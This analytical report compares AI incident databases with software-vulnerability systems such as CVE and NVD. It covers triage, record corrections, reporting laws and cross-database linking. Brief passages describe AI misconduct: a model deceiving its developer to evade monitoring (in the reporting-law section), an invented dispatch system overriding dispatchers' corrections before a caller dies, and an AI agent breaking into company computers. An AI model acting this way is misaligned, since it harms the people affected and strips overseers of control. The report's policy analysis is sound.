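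Publishing the results matters as much as collecting them. In September 2026 CISA released a plan to improve the quality of CVE data, but experts complained that the agency had not released the baseline measurements or dealt with product identifiers (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without those measurements, nobody outside CISA can tell whether the plan works.

### NIST's plans for automation

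NIST is looking for ways to automate some of the NVD's enrichment. Its request for ideas, published on 12 August 2026, contained 30 questions, Poireault reports, and answers were due by 13 October. NIST asked which tasks AI could take over, which should stay under human review and how to keep automated decisions open to audit, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. It also asked whether existing identifiers, product names and severity scores were adequate for AI-driven work, as ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes.

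NIST had already started building V-etalon, an AI tool that helps enrich records, which it describes in *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. NIST hopes the tool will also provide a basis for evaluating vulnerability information. In *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), the agency promised to discuss the problems and early results of its automated workflow at a September webinar.

The NVD is well placed to test such a tool because it has many years of records that its analysts enriched by hand. But those analysts sometimes rated identically worded flaws differently, so a tool that reproduced their work perfectly would also reproduce their inconsistencies. AI databases have far fewer human labels. Having two people independently label a few hundred incidents would be a modest project, and every later model could be tested against those labels.

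### A triage rule for 10,000 reports a year

Suppose an AI incident database receives 10,000 reports a year and has two full-time editors, who together work 3,000 hours a year. That volume is well beyond today's scale, since the AIID had received fewer than 6,000 submissions in total by spring 2026. At the AIID's ratio of about four submissions to each incident, 10,000 reports would produce about 2,500 new records.

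Full research on every record, at 90 minutes each, would take 3,750 hours. The editors don't have that much time even before they do anything else, so they need a rule for dividing it. Software drafts all the fields, and an editor reads each draft for a few minutes and assigns the record to one of three levels:

- **Full research** if any source reports a death, a serious injury or more than 1,000 people harmed; if the system is still running and could do the same thing again; or if two models disagree about whether harm occurred. When too many records qualify, deaths and continuing dangers come first.
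- **A quick check** of severity and cause if a source reports any other harm to an identifiable person or group.
- **Software only** for everything else, with a visible "unreviewed" label.

The time would divide like this, using guesses for how long each task takes:

| Task | Number | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking reports and matching them to records | 10,000 | 5 minutes | 833 |
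| Reading drafts and assigning a level | 2,500 | 6 minutes | 250 |
| Corrections and complaints | – | – | 600 |
| Random audits | 400 | 30 minutes | 200 |
| Full research | 600 | 90 minutes | 900 |
| Quick checks | 860 | 15 minutes | 215 |
| **Total** | | | **2,998** |

That leaves 1,040 records, or 42%, with software labels alone. Half the audits should come from this group. If about a fifth of its labels are wrong, those audits would give its error rate to within 5.5 percentage points. If the rate is much higher, the editors could move hours from full research to quick checks.

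The rule includes continuing danger because severity alone is a poor guide to urgency. US federal policy has moved the same way. CISA (2026) ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin in September as part of a shift from severity scores to evidence of attacks and exposure. Unlike NIST's criteria of April 2026, the rule requires an editor to look briefly at every record before setting any aside.

The plan works poorly as the number of reports grows. If reports rose by half, to 15,000, the extra checking would leave time for only about 380 full investigations and no quick checks. At about 20,000 reports, the editors would spend all their time sorting. Better matching software would then help more than better labelling software, because checking and matching takes more time than any other task that grows with the number of reports.

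The rule also overlooks some kinds of harm. The AIID's Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Nobody died and no particular viewer was clearly injured, so the record could easily get only software labels, even though the harm to society might be large. Paeth and colleagues consider such cases among the most pressing and most difficult to identify.

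Incidents with little press coverage are at a similar disadvantage. A death in a country with few reporters may appear in one short article that doesn't mention an AI system's role until the last paragraph. Two models can both miss that role, and their agreement would then keep the incident out of full research. The editors could reserve perhaps 50 of the 600 full-research places for languages and regions whose records seldom qualify.

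Triage would also bias research that used only the complete records, because those would mostly describe deaths and continuing dangers. Each record should show how thoroughly it was reviewed, and researchers can use the randomly audited records to correct for the bias.

Severity can also change after the first decision. An incident that begins as a customer complaint may turn out months later to have affected thousands of people, and the editors would never look at it again if they ran the rule only once. The software should apply the rule again whenever a record gains a report.

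## Correcting and reclassifying old records

A record that is accurate when an editor publishes it can soon become wrong. An editor who wrote up the warehouse accident from the earliest reports would have recorded that at least 17 people were in hospital and that a can had fallen off a shelf. Within about a day, other reports had replaced both details.

Other changes take years because they depend on the outcome of a lawsuit. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), while a lawsuit is pending, editors write that the company "allegedly" caused harm. If a court finds a violation, they state the finding directly, but they keep "allegedly" if the company settles without admitting wrongdoing.

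Names change too. The OECD called AIM the AI Incidents Monitor before adding "Hazards" to the name. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is the same as one with that name in 2026. Links to old articles also stop working, and editors revise their categories.

The simplest way to correct or reclassify an old record is to overwrite its values. This keeps the record current, but anyone who quoted the earlier version now seems to have misquoted it.

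### One record over three revisions

Suppose a database editor had opened a record of the warehouse accident on the first day because they suspected a robot was involved. The casualty figures and causes below come from real articles, but the third version and the official report behind it are invented.

| | Version 1, December 2018 | Version 2, a day later | Version 3, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Provisional | Published | Rejected: not an AI incident |
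| Cause | Can fell off a shelf | Automated machine punctured the can | Automated machine punctured the can |
| People in hospital | At least 17 | 24 | 24 |
| Treated at the scene | Unknown | 30 | 30 |
| AI involvement | Suspected | Reported | None, since the machine followed fixed instructions |
| Reason for the change | – | Later news reports | Official report on the machine |

A blog post written on the first evening cites this record for the figure of 17. If the database overwrites its records, a reader who follows the link in 2027 sees a figure of 24 people in hospital and no sign that it has changed. If the editors deleted the record when they rejected it, the reader gets an error page. If the database keeps dated versions, the link opens version 1 under a notice that the figure and cause have changed and that the database no longer counts the event.

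Each record needs a permanent identifier, a number and date for each version, and provenance for each value. For the figure of 24, the provenance would include the article it came from, the editor who entered it and the value it replaced. If software chose a value, the database should also store the model's version and instructions.

Each value needs one date for when the event happened and another for when the value entered the database. The 24 workers went to hospital on 5 December, but the figure entered the database a day later. A researcher needs the second date to work out what a regulator could have known on a particular day.

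Provenance also helps editors find other values that need changing. If somebody rated the accident's severity from a count of 17 people in hospital, the software can flag that rating for review when the count changes to 24.

The AIID has part of this system. Its editors should correct errors openly and explain any change to what an incident covers, but they don't have to add notes about later developments. They update the summary only if new information changes the essential event, harm or role of AI. Researchers can find earlier wording by comparing dated exports of the whole database. Atherton and McGregor advise them to record the date of the export they used.

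### How CVE marks a bad record

A CVE identifier stays on the list even if its record turns out to be invalid. The CNA changes the record's status to "rejected" and has to explain why. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page explains that the record is kept so that users who come across the identifier know it is invalid. The NVD also keeps records of repaired flaws, because some people still run the old software.

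If two identifiers turn out to describe one flaw, the CNA keeps one and rejects the other. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA should consider which identifier came first and which one people use more. If one record covers two flaws, the CNA can split it and assign a new identifier.

When people disagree about whether a flaw is real, the CNA can tag the record as "disputed". It must add an explanation, and CVE Program members must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*.

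Few published records reach either state. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted them in January 2026 for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026):

| Year in the identifier | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 517 | 86 | 126 |
| 2024 | 547 | 190 | 105 |
| 2025 | 1,545 | 103 | 120 |

(Beardsley gives 85 for 2025 in the third column, but lists separately another 18 that people had disputed before the CNA rejected them.)

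CNAs withdrew between 0.3% and 0.5% of the records they had published. Beardsley suggests that most records may be largely sound, or that disputing one may be too much trouble. He also concludes that a disputed tag doesn't mean a record will be rejected. That fits 2023 and 2025, when about one in eight disputed records were rejected, but in 2024 the share was 44% (82 of 187). These shares exclude disputes that ended with the CNA removing the tag.

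Beardsley had to reconstruct the counts from the edit history of a public code repository because CVE records don't come with an easy way to see their past changes. The NVD, by contrast, publishes a log of changes for every record, according to its *CVE FAQs*.

When a CNA rejects a record, the NVD removes everything from its entry except the description, which then gives the reason for the rejection. This makes sense for software, since a scanner might otherwise keep flagging a flaw that doesn't exist. An AI incident database has less reason to clear the fields. It could leave them visible under a warning and exclude the record from its totals, so researchers can still see what an earlier study counted.

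The NVD's label "Modified After Enrichment" means that a CVE record has changed since the NVD added its severity score or product list, which may now be out of date. NIST no longer checks this routinely, so readers have to look at the changes themselves or ask for a review. The label would be more useful if it named the field that had changed, because a corrected description is more likely to affect the severity score than a corrected web address.

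### Merged names and dead links

The AIID keeps a shared list of companies, people and systems, and its editors merge duplicate entries. They choose which name to keep, and the software updates every incident that used the other name and redirects the retired page. The ordinary editing tools cannot undo a merge. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop after a bad merge and preserve the affected records, because repairing the damage may require restoring part of the database.

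An editor could easily go wrong in merging "Facebook" into "Meta." Facebook is the former name of the company Meta, which would justify a merge, but it is also the name of a social network that Meta still runs, and the AIID's rules forbid merging a company with its product. Redirecting every mention of "Facebook" to "Meta" would erase the difference between incidents on the network and incidents elsewhere in the company.

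Merging two names for the same company changes totals even when the merge is correct. If 60 incident records list Facebook as a company, 40 list Meta and none list both, the merge raises Meta's total from 40 to 100 without any new incidents. Storing the name each source used, along with the current name, would let researchers reproduce the old figures.

Redirects work only for pages that the database controls, but most of its evidence is on other people's websites. A member of the CVE Program (2017) mailing list proposed automatically replacing broken links with links to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The same message noted that the archive had never saved some of the older pages and that a saved copy might not be useful. Readers would also need a label identifying the page as an archived copy.

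The problem remained eight years later. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) describe a pilot project to copy the contents of every linked page and let people retrieve the copies by CVE identifier. The project's developers expected to start beta testing around January 2026. In its current rules, the program asks CNAs to consider how long their pages will last and suggests redirects or an archive.

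The AIID avoids much of this trouble by storing the full text of each report when it arrives. Editors remove advertisements and menus but must keep the wording. If a source is hard to convert, they should keep the original file where possible so that another editor can check the result. The stored text also helps when a page changes later. If a newspaper corrects "17" to "24" at the same address, the stored text shows that the editor who entered 17 didn't invent it.

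### False trends from new methods

Correcting one record affects the people who use it, but changing the labelling method can distort every chart drawn from the database. In November 2024, the OECD replaced AIM's older machine-learning classifier with language models and began relabelling earlier entries.

Suppose AIM receives 1,000 AI-related events a day, and the old method labels 24 of them as incidents or hazards while the new one labels 30. A chart would then show a 25% increase in November 2024, even if the amount of harm had not changed.

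Relabelling may make this worse. The OECD describes the task as relabelling "historical incidents and hazards", which could mean only the entries already in AIM. If so, the new models can remove old entries but cannot recover events that the old classifier threw away. The OECD can measure the effect by running both methods on the same events. These invented results cover ten days, or 10,000 events:

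| | New method: incident or hazard | New method: neither |
|---|---|---|
| Old method: incident or hazard | 180 | 60 |
| Old method: neither | 120 | 9,640 |

The old method yields 240 entries and the new one 300, again a 25% increase. But if the OECD relabels only the 240 old entries, 180 remain, and the chart shows a false increase of 67%, from 180 to 300. To remove the break, the OECD would have to go back to all the original events, including the rejected ones.

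The sample has to be large because the two methods agree about most events. The margin of error for the difference depends on the events they label differently:

*margin = 1.96 × √(old only + new only)*

The margin here is 1.96 × √(60 + 120), or about 26. The new method therefore adds between 34 and 86 entries, an increase of roughly 14% to 36%. A single day's events would have given six extra entries with a margin of eight, which is too uncertain to establish a difference.

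One correction factor may not suit every year or type of harm. An older classifier might handle car crashes well but miss most chatbot incidents, so the sample should include events from several years. The OECD should also keep the old method's results, because a company can withdraw the language model it supplies, and then no one could repeat the comparison. The comparison measures only how much the old and new methods' results differ, so people still have to check which labels are right.

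Other databases leave old records alone. The NVD has no plans to give version 3 severity scores to flaws published before 20 December 2015, and intends to handle the move to version 4 similarly. Any chart of scores that crosses that date therefore has a permanent break.

The AIID's policy falls between the two. Editors apply the current guide to new incidents and to old ones they are actively revising, while larger clean-ups need a defined scope and a change record that allows recovery. The October 2026 guide expanded the standard vocabulary for AI agents. Editors should now add a system category to each new incident if the evidence supports one, but they needn't research it for an old incident they are editing for another reason. The number of incidents tagged as involving agents could therefore rise after October 2026 partly because editors began tagging them consistently. Tagging a random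 sample of 2025 incidents under the new guide would show how much of the rise was real.

Rules about what qualifies matter even more. The AI Incident Database describes its admission rules as "adaptive criteria" that grow over time. Mengesha and colleagues examined 12 records from 2025 about chatbots and self-harm, and half of them describe safety tests or give broad accounts of a problem. Under the October 2026 guide, editors would normally class test failures without real consequences and general claims with no identifiable event as issues, or leave them out. If they applied this strictly to new submissions, a year with the same events as 2025 might produce only six records, purely because of the rules.

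The safest approach is to add new labels beside the old ones. AIM could publish one series under the old method up to November 2024 and another under the new method for as far back as the original event records survive, showing both for the years where they overlap. This would take more storage and make the website harder to read, but researchers could see where the method changed instead of mistaking the change for a trend.

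### Requests from companies and people

Companies sometimes have good reason to complain about a record. An editor may have named the wrong developer, or a later investigation may have cleared the system. But companies also have an interest in getting embarrassing records removed.

Anyone can challenge a CVE record, but they should try to settle the matter with the CNA before following a formal procedure. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* required CNAs to offer a public way to start a dispute and each side to document its reasons. VulDB publicly quotes or paraphrases the complaint and withdraws an entry only if the entry is entirely wrong.

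The procedure works less well when neither side gives way. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, some members suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make the final decision. Others thought showing users both views was more valuable. For AI incidents, showing both is usually better, since a small database can't investigate a company's internal systems. But a large company could dispute every record about itself with little effort. The database should attach each dispute to a particular value and ask for evidence. Amazon, for instance, could then dispute whether the machine in its warehouse used AI without casting doubt on the number of people hospitalized, which was 24.

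The NVD accepts challenges to its severity scores if the challenger supports them with public information. This lets others check the correction, but the same rule in an AI database would be unfair to a patient whose only proof is a medical file. An editor could examine such evidence privately and publish a note saying so.

The AIID's policy protects the record in most cases, since a settlement or apology doesn't remove an incident and editors can attach a company's response. One such response is Facebook's statement that it had removed 610 accounts, 89 pages and other material in a case involving The BL, a media company. The AI Incident Database calls the account detailed but points out that it omits how Facebook would prevent a repeat. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the incident. A removed incident should still have a page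 giving the reason, as in CVE, so that the database keeps evidence of its own mistakes.

It is less clear how to complain about an entry. The AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page gives an email address for collaboration and a public tracker for software bugs, but no separate address for corrections. The OECD's methodology for AIM includes no procedure for disputing an entry. A correction form, a deadline for replying and a public log of decisions would take little effort.

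Private individuals have a stronger claim than companies to have their names removed. AIID editors normally describe a victim by group, such as "elderly scam victims", and add a name only if it materially improves the record. If a name does get in, editors should remove it from every stored version, since readers could otherwise find it in the version history, and leave a dated note that they took out personal information. They cannot remove it from exports that other people have already downloaded, so it is much safer to decide before publishing whether to name someone.

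## Sharing records across databases and countries

A company that runs an AI system usually knows far more about the system's failures than journalists do. Since 2025, governments in Europe and the US have begun requiring some of these companies to report serious incidents. Officials mostly keep these reports confidential, so one death could lead to several official reports and a news article without anyone recording that they describe the same event.

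### Who has to report, and to whom

Four legal duties matter most:

| Law and who it covers | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National authority where the incident happened, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No duty to publish |
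| EU AI Act, Article 55: developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53: developers of frontier models | Death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
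| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027: developers of frontier models | Same definition as California | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish |

The European definition requires harm that has already happened. California's is wider in one respect. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises a catastrophic risk, is reportable there even if nobody is hurt. New York adopted the same definition and dropped an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

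Under *Article 73*, a supplier must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The deadlines in the table are the latest dates allowed. Article 55 gives no number of days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen model weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

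The Commission published a reporting form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). For high-risk systems, the Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 73*). It released draft guidance with a form almost two months late (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025) and does not appear to have finalised either.

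Mengesha and colleagues criticise the EU for sending reports to different bodies without requiring anyone to consolidate or publish them. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because Article 73 also requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident. But the Commission doesn't have to combine these notices into one set of records, and the public sees none of them. California's yearly summary will help only a little, because the state laws cover so few companies that officials will have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

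Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had listed China, Brazil and Canada alongside the EU as having enacted or proposed such rules. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. China's rules for generative AI require companies to report illegal content they discover, so whether China has AI incident reporting depends on whether illegal content counts as an "incident".

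In the US, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333 in June 2026. According to McGregor, the bill would define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and create a path to federal reporting that begins with voluntary reports.

### Why Article 73 will produce few reports before 2028

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Systems used for purposes such as hiring or emergency dispatch have until 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change Article 73's starting date, but it postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, and without that definition it is hard to tell who has to report.

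Suppliers may never have to file a report on older systems. In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, a supplier can keep selling new copies of the old design without coming under the Act. Systems for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030. A low number of reports in 2028 would therefore not show that few systems are failing.

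Companies will file some reports under other laws. The amendment moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. If the bear-repellent accident happened in a European warehouse after that, the manufacturer would probably report it as a machinery incident. Banks already report major computer failures under a separate financial law, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they would make an additional AI Act report only if the incident affected fundamental rights. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

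Each of these arrangements saves companies from reporting twice, but anyone counting AI incidents in Europe would need access to at least four sets of confidential files.

Companies can also disagree with lawyers about whether an event qualifies. Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU in 2026 that the AI Act may not have required. Six weeks later, Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents might not be. The definition allows both views. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a company's computers but damages nothing, it is doubtful that this counts as "serious harm to property".

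### One death, three records

An invented case shows how records of the same incident can diverge. In March 2028, an ambulance service in Belgium uses new software to rank emergency calls. A German company supplies the software, which runs on a model from a developer in California. After an update, the software keeps moving calls down the queue even when dispatchers move them back up, and a caller dies while waiting for an ambulance.

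The German company has ten days to report the death to the Belgian authority. The Californian developer reports to the AI Office, since its model contributed to the death. A Belgian newspaper runs a story, and a public incident database picks it up. The three records might look like this:

| | Belgian authority | AI Office | Public database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The German software company | The Californian developer | The ambulance service |
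| System | Product name, version and EU registration number | Model name and version | "An AI dispatch system" |
| Date | 3 March, when the caller died | 9 March, when the developer found the fault | 15 March, when the article appeared |
| What happened | One death | Model overrode human corrections | Patients waited for hours |

Every row differs, so matching software would find almost nothing in common among the records. The Belgian authority has to notify the Commission, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so both confidential reports could reach the same institution without anyone recognising that they describe the same event. Someone adding up the three databases would count the event three times.

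The developer might have to file more reports. It would have to decide whether a model that overrides dispatchers is a "loss of control" under Californian law. If it is, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

If the Californian developer sells the dispatch software itself, it would report to the AI Office under the amended Act instead of the Belgian authority. The AI Office must then forward the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the provision requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority about a death in Belgium, but not the Belgian authority. This looks like an oversight, and the AI Office could fix it by also informing the country where the harm occurred.

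Even officials in the same institution can't always combine their information. For AI built into very large online platforms, the Commission enforces both the AI Act and the EU's platform law. The amendment's preamble allows it to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

The easiest remedy is to add a box to every form for the reference numbers of other reports about the same event. The German company could give its report's reference number to the Californian developer when it complains about the model, and the developer could include that number when it reports to the AI Office. This would link the two confidential records and take about a minute.

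Publicly linking a confidential report to an entry in a public incident database would reveal that a company had made the report. The authority can avoid this by noting the entry's number in its own file and publishing only the total number of matches.

That total would be surprisingly valuable. Nobody knows how many serious AI incidents happen, but two overlapping lists allow an estimate that ecologists have long used to count animals:

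*total incidents ≈ (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both*

Suppose regulators receive 60 reports in a year, public databases hold 100 incidents of the same kind, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total, including incidents on neither list, is 60 × 100 ÷ 20 = 300, of which 140 are on at least one list. If officials recognise only 10 of the 20 matches, the estimate doubles to 600. The formula also treats the lists as independent, which makes the estimate too low because a dramatic death is more likely than other incidents to reach both a newspaper and a regulator.

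### Aliases

Software security has had this problem for years, since one flaw can be listed in many databases, each with its own identifier for it. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) describes the main databases, which include CVE, GitHub's advisory database, a European database, two Japanese ones and two Chinese ones.

An *alias* is a stored link between two identifiers that refer to the same thing. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, a common layout for records about open-source software, has a field for aliases. GitHub's entry for Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program, lists the flaw's CVE identifier, CVE-2021-44228, as an alias, so software that reads both databases can show one flaw instead of two.

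OSV aliases work in both directions and chain together, so if A is an alias of B and B is an alias of C, then A and C count as the same flaw. This saves people from having to link every pair of databases, but one bad link can wrongly merge many records. If a Linux distributor issued one notice for an update that repairs three flaws and listed all three CVE numbers as aliases, software would treat the three flaws as one. For such notices, OSV has other fields that connect records without declaring them identical.

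AI incident databases would also need to distinguish aliases from "part of" links from the start. The AIID's Incident 711 covers a US investigation into more than a dozen Tesla accidents. If another database has a record for each crash, those records should link to Incident 711 as "part of", because linking them as aliases would merge all the crashes into one incident.

Missing aliases cause the opposite error, an overcount. Suppose five databases each list the same 1,000 flaws. Four of them use aliases to link their entries to the fifth, but each leaves 5% of its entries unlinked. Joining the databases by alias then gives 1,000 + 4 × 50 = 1,200 flaws, which is 20% too many.

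AI databases have few such links today, so researchers keep redoing the matching. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to merge three databases into 9,001 incidents. If each database imported those matches as provisional aliases, marked as suggested by software, the next team could correct the existing list instead of building a new one.

### Four ways to number software flaws

CVE, OSV, the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) and GCVE, a decentralised alternative from Luxembourg's CIRCL security centre, handle numbering differently:

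| System | Who assigns numbers | How it removes duplicates | How duplicates arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Hundreds of CNAs, which share one list and one set of rules | If two numbers turn out to describe one flaw, the CNA rejects one | Two CNAs number the same flaw without noticing |
| OSV | Each participating database uses its own numbers | Software joins records through aliases | An alias is missing |
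| EUVD | The EU's cybersecurity agency adds its own number | Entries refer to the CVE number where one exists | Almost every flaw gains a second number |
| GCVE | Independent authorities assign numbers without central approval | Each CVE number has one fixed GCVE equivalent | Two authorities number the same flaw, and neither has to withdraw |

CVE is the only one of the four that tries to prevent duplicates by rule, and the limited evidence suggests the rule works fairly well. CNAs have withdrawn, for any reason, fewer than one in 200 of the records they published in recent years, so the duplicates they caught are an even smaller share, though others may have gone unnoticed. The Agent Incident Registry's curators had no shared number and had to merge about a fifth of their candidates. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the curators deliberately searched overlapping sources, but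 a shared number saves a lot of work.

The EUVD doesn't create confusion as long as people follow its CVE references. Adding its total to CVE's would count flaws twice, since most are in both databases. The EUVD lets Europe number and publish a flaw even if the CVE list is unavailable.

GCVE puts the authority's number inside the identifier. GCVE-1-2026-0001 would be the first flaw that authority number 1 recorded in 2026. The number 0 is reserved for CVE, so Log4Shell is GCVE-0-2021-44228. Two authorities can never use the same identifier for different flaws, and neither has to wait for permission. But one flaw can easily end up with several identifiers, so GCVE needs good links between records more than CVE does.

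For AI incidents, GCVE's approach is the most realistic, because no organisation has the authority to run a single list. The AIID has already proposed a similar format, in which identifiers such as "AIID:101.3" begin with the database's name. The OECD's monitor could use "AIM:" and a regulator could use its own prefix without negotiation. Aliases would then connect the records.

Even when databases share a number for an event, people linking the records still have to match the system's name. Mandl and Mandl give the example of the faulty logging component, which has the file name "log4j-core-2.14.1.jar" on a computer, a longer name in the registry that distributes it and a third name in the NVD's format. An AI model can similarly have one name in a chatbot's menu, another for programmers who pay to use it and a third on the file that contains its weights. Software distributors also sometimes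 repair an old version without changing its number. An AI company can likewise change a chatbot's hidden instructions but keep the model's name, which is another reason to record the date of the failure.

### When linked records disagree

Linking two records makes their contradictions visible. Software flaw databases often list different severities, versions and dates for the same flaw, and AI databases will too.

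When databases disagree, taking the newest value is a bad rule. In the warehouse accident, an article published a year later might repeat the early count of 17 people in hospital, and the rule would replace the correct figure of 24. A majority vote fails when several outlets copy one mistaken story. Always preferring one database also works poorly, because no source has all the facts. In the ambulance case, the developer knows which model was running, while the ambulance service knows how many callers waited.

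A better rule ranks sources separately for each field. For the model's version, a database could prefer the developer's statement, then the software supplier's, then a newspaper's. For the number of people harmed, it could prefer an official investigation, then the ambulance service, then the press, with the developer last because it has the most to gain from a low figure. The record would display the preferred value but keep the others and their sources.

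Each value in a shared record needs a citation to its original source as well as the database that supplied it, so readers can tell when several databases agree only because they rely on the same article.

Databases that exchange corrections regularly also need to know who changed what. The standard method in software is to compare both current values with the last one they shared:

| Last shared value | Database A now | Database B now | What to do |
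|---|---|---|---|
| 1 injured | 1 injured | 2 injured | Accept B's correction |
| 1 injured | 2 injured | 2 injured | Nothing, since they agree |
| 1 injured | 3 injured | 2 injured | Keep both and ask an editor |

Without the first column, software can't distinguish a correction from an outdated value. Only the case in the last row needs a person, so editors could handle many exchanges a day.

### The OECD's 29 criteria as a common core

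Databases can exchange records more easily if they describe incidents in the same terms, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, even on what an "incident" is. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is the strongest candidate for a common vocabulary. It has 29 criteria and uses the same definition of an incident as AIM. A&O Shearman reports that the Commission's draft guidance is meant to align with it, and McGregor says it prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO.

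Sidhu and colleagues compared it with the Commission's draft form and a template from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The three ask for quite different things:

| | OECD | Commission | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | How people use it, how autonomous it is, whether several systems interacted | EU registration number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Technical documents about the model, system and data |
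| The cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, with a final answer later | Detailed categories from the start |
| Who was affected | A wide range of groups, such as children, businesses or trade unions | Mainly users | – |
| The harm | Type and severity | Type and severity | Type and severity, plus whether it can be remedied, whether people had a choice and how often it happens |

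The ambulance case shows how converting a record from one form to another can lose information. The dispatchers used the software, but the caller who died did not, so a form that focuses on users might record no users harmed. An OECD record could include the caller among the people affected. Converting that record to the Commission's form could remove the caller from the count of people harmed, although death would still appear as the type of harm.

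Converting in the other direction requires guessing. The German company might write that "the software reversed the dispatchers' changes" without knowing why. The OECD's criteria distinguish between AI as a direct cause and AI as a contributing factor, and a program that has to pick one will turn the company's description into a claim about cause. The program should enter "unknown" and attach the original sentence. Neither of the other forms includes CSET's question about choice, which matters here because someone who calls an ambulance can't opt out of the software.

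Dates can be ambiguous even within one form. The Commission asks when an incident started, ended and was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it doesn't define these terms. The "end" could be the day the company repaired the software or the day the harm stopped.

The OECD's framework is good enough to use as a shared vocabulary, but only a few of its 29 criteria could be compulsory. The AIID's submission form requires seven fields, and people who submit news articles would not know the answers to many more. A sensible minimum would be the identifier, aliases, country, date of harm, system, type of harm and source. Databases could exchange data on the other criteria when they have it, and keep the original form of anything that doesn't fit the framework.

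The OECD could test the framework with little effort by converting 100 AIID records to the 29 criteria and back, then counting how many values stay the same. Fields that end up empty or changed would show where the framework needs work.

### Why companies and governments don't share

Technical standards won't help if nobody contributes. McGregor founded the AIID expecting companies and governments to run their own collections and share them, which is why he named its parent organisation the Responsible AI "Collaborative". He writes that, eight years later, this federation has not developed as its founders hoped.

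He thinks the main obstacle for companies is liability law. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and an incident record describes harm. In a US lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can usually demand a company's internal documents. A frank account of what went wrong, why, and how many people it affected would help safety engineers most, but it would also do the company the most damage in court.

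The legal danger to companies has grown. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability claims. Companies still collect complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but they avoid describing them as harm.

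Governments face more political resistance to publishing reports of harm than to publishing security flaws. Few people object when an agency publishes security flaws, because companies and the public both benefit, but reports of harm can increase what powerful companies owe in court. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its power to publish product hazards, and companies still contest it.

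McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and widen the collection later. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

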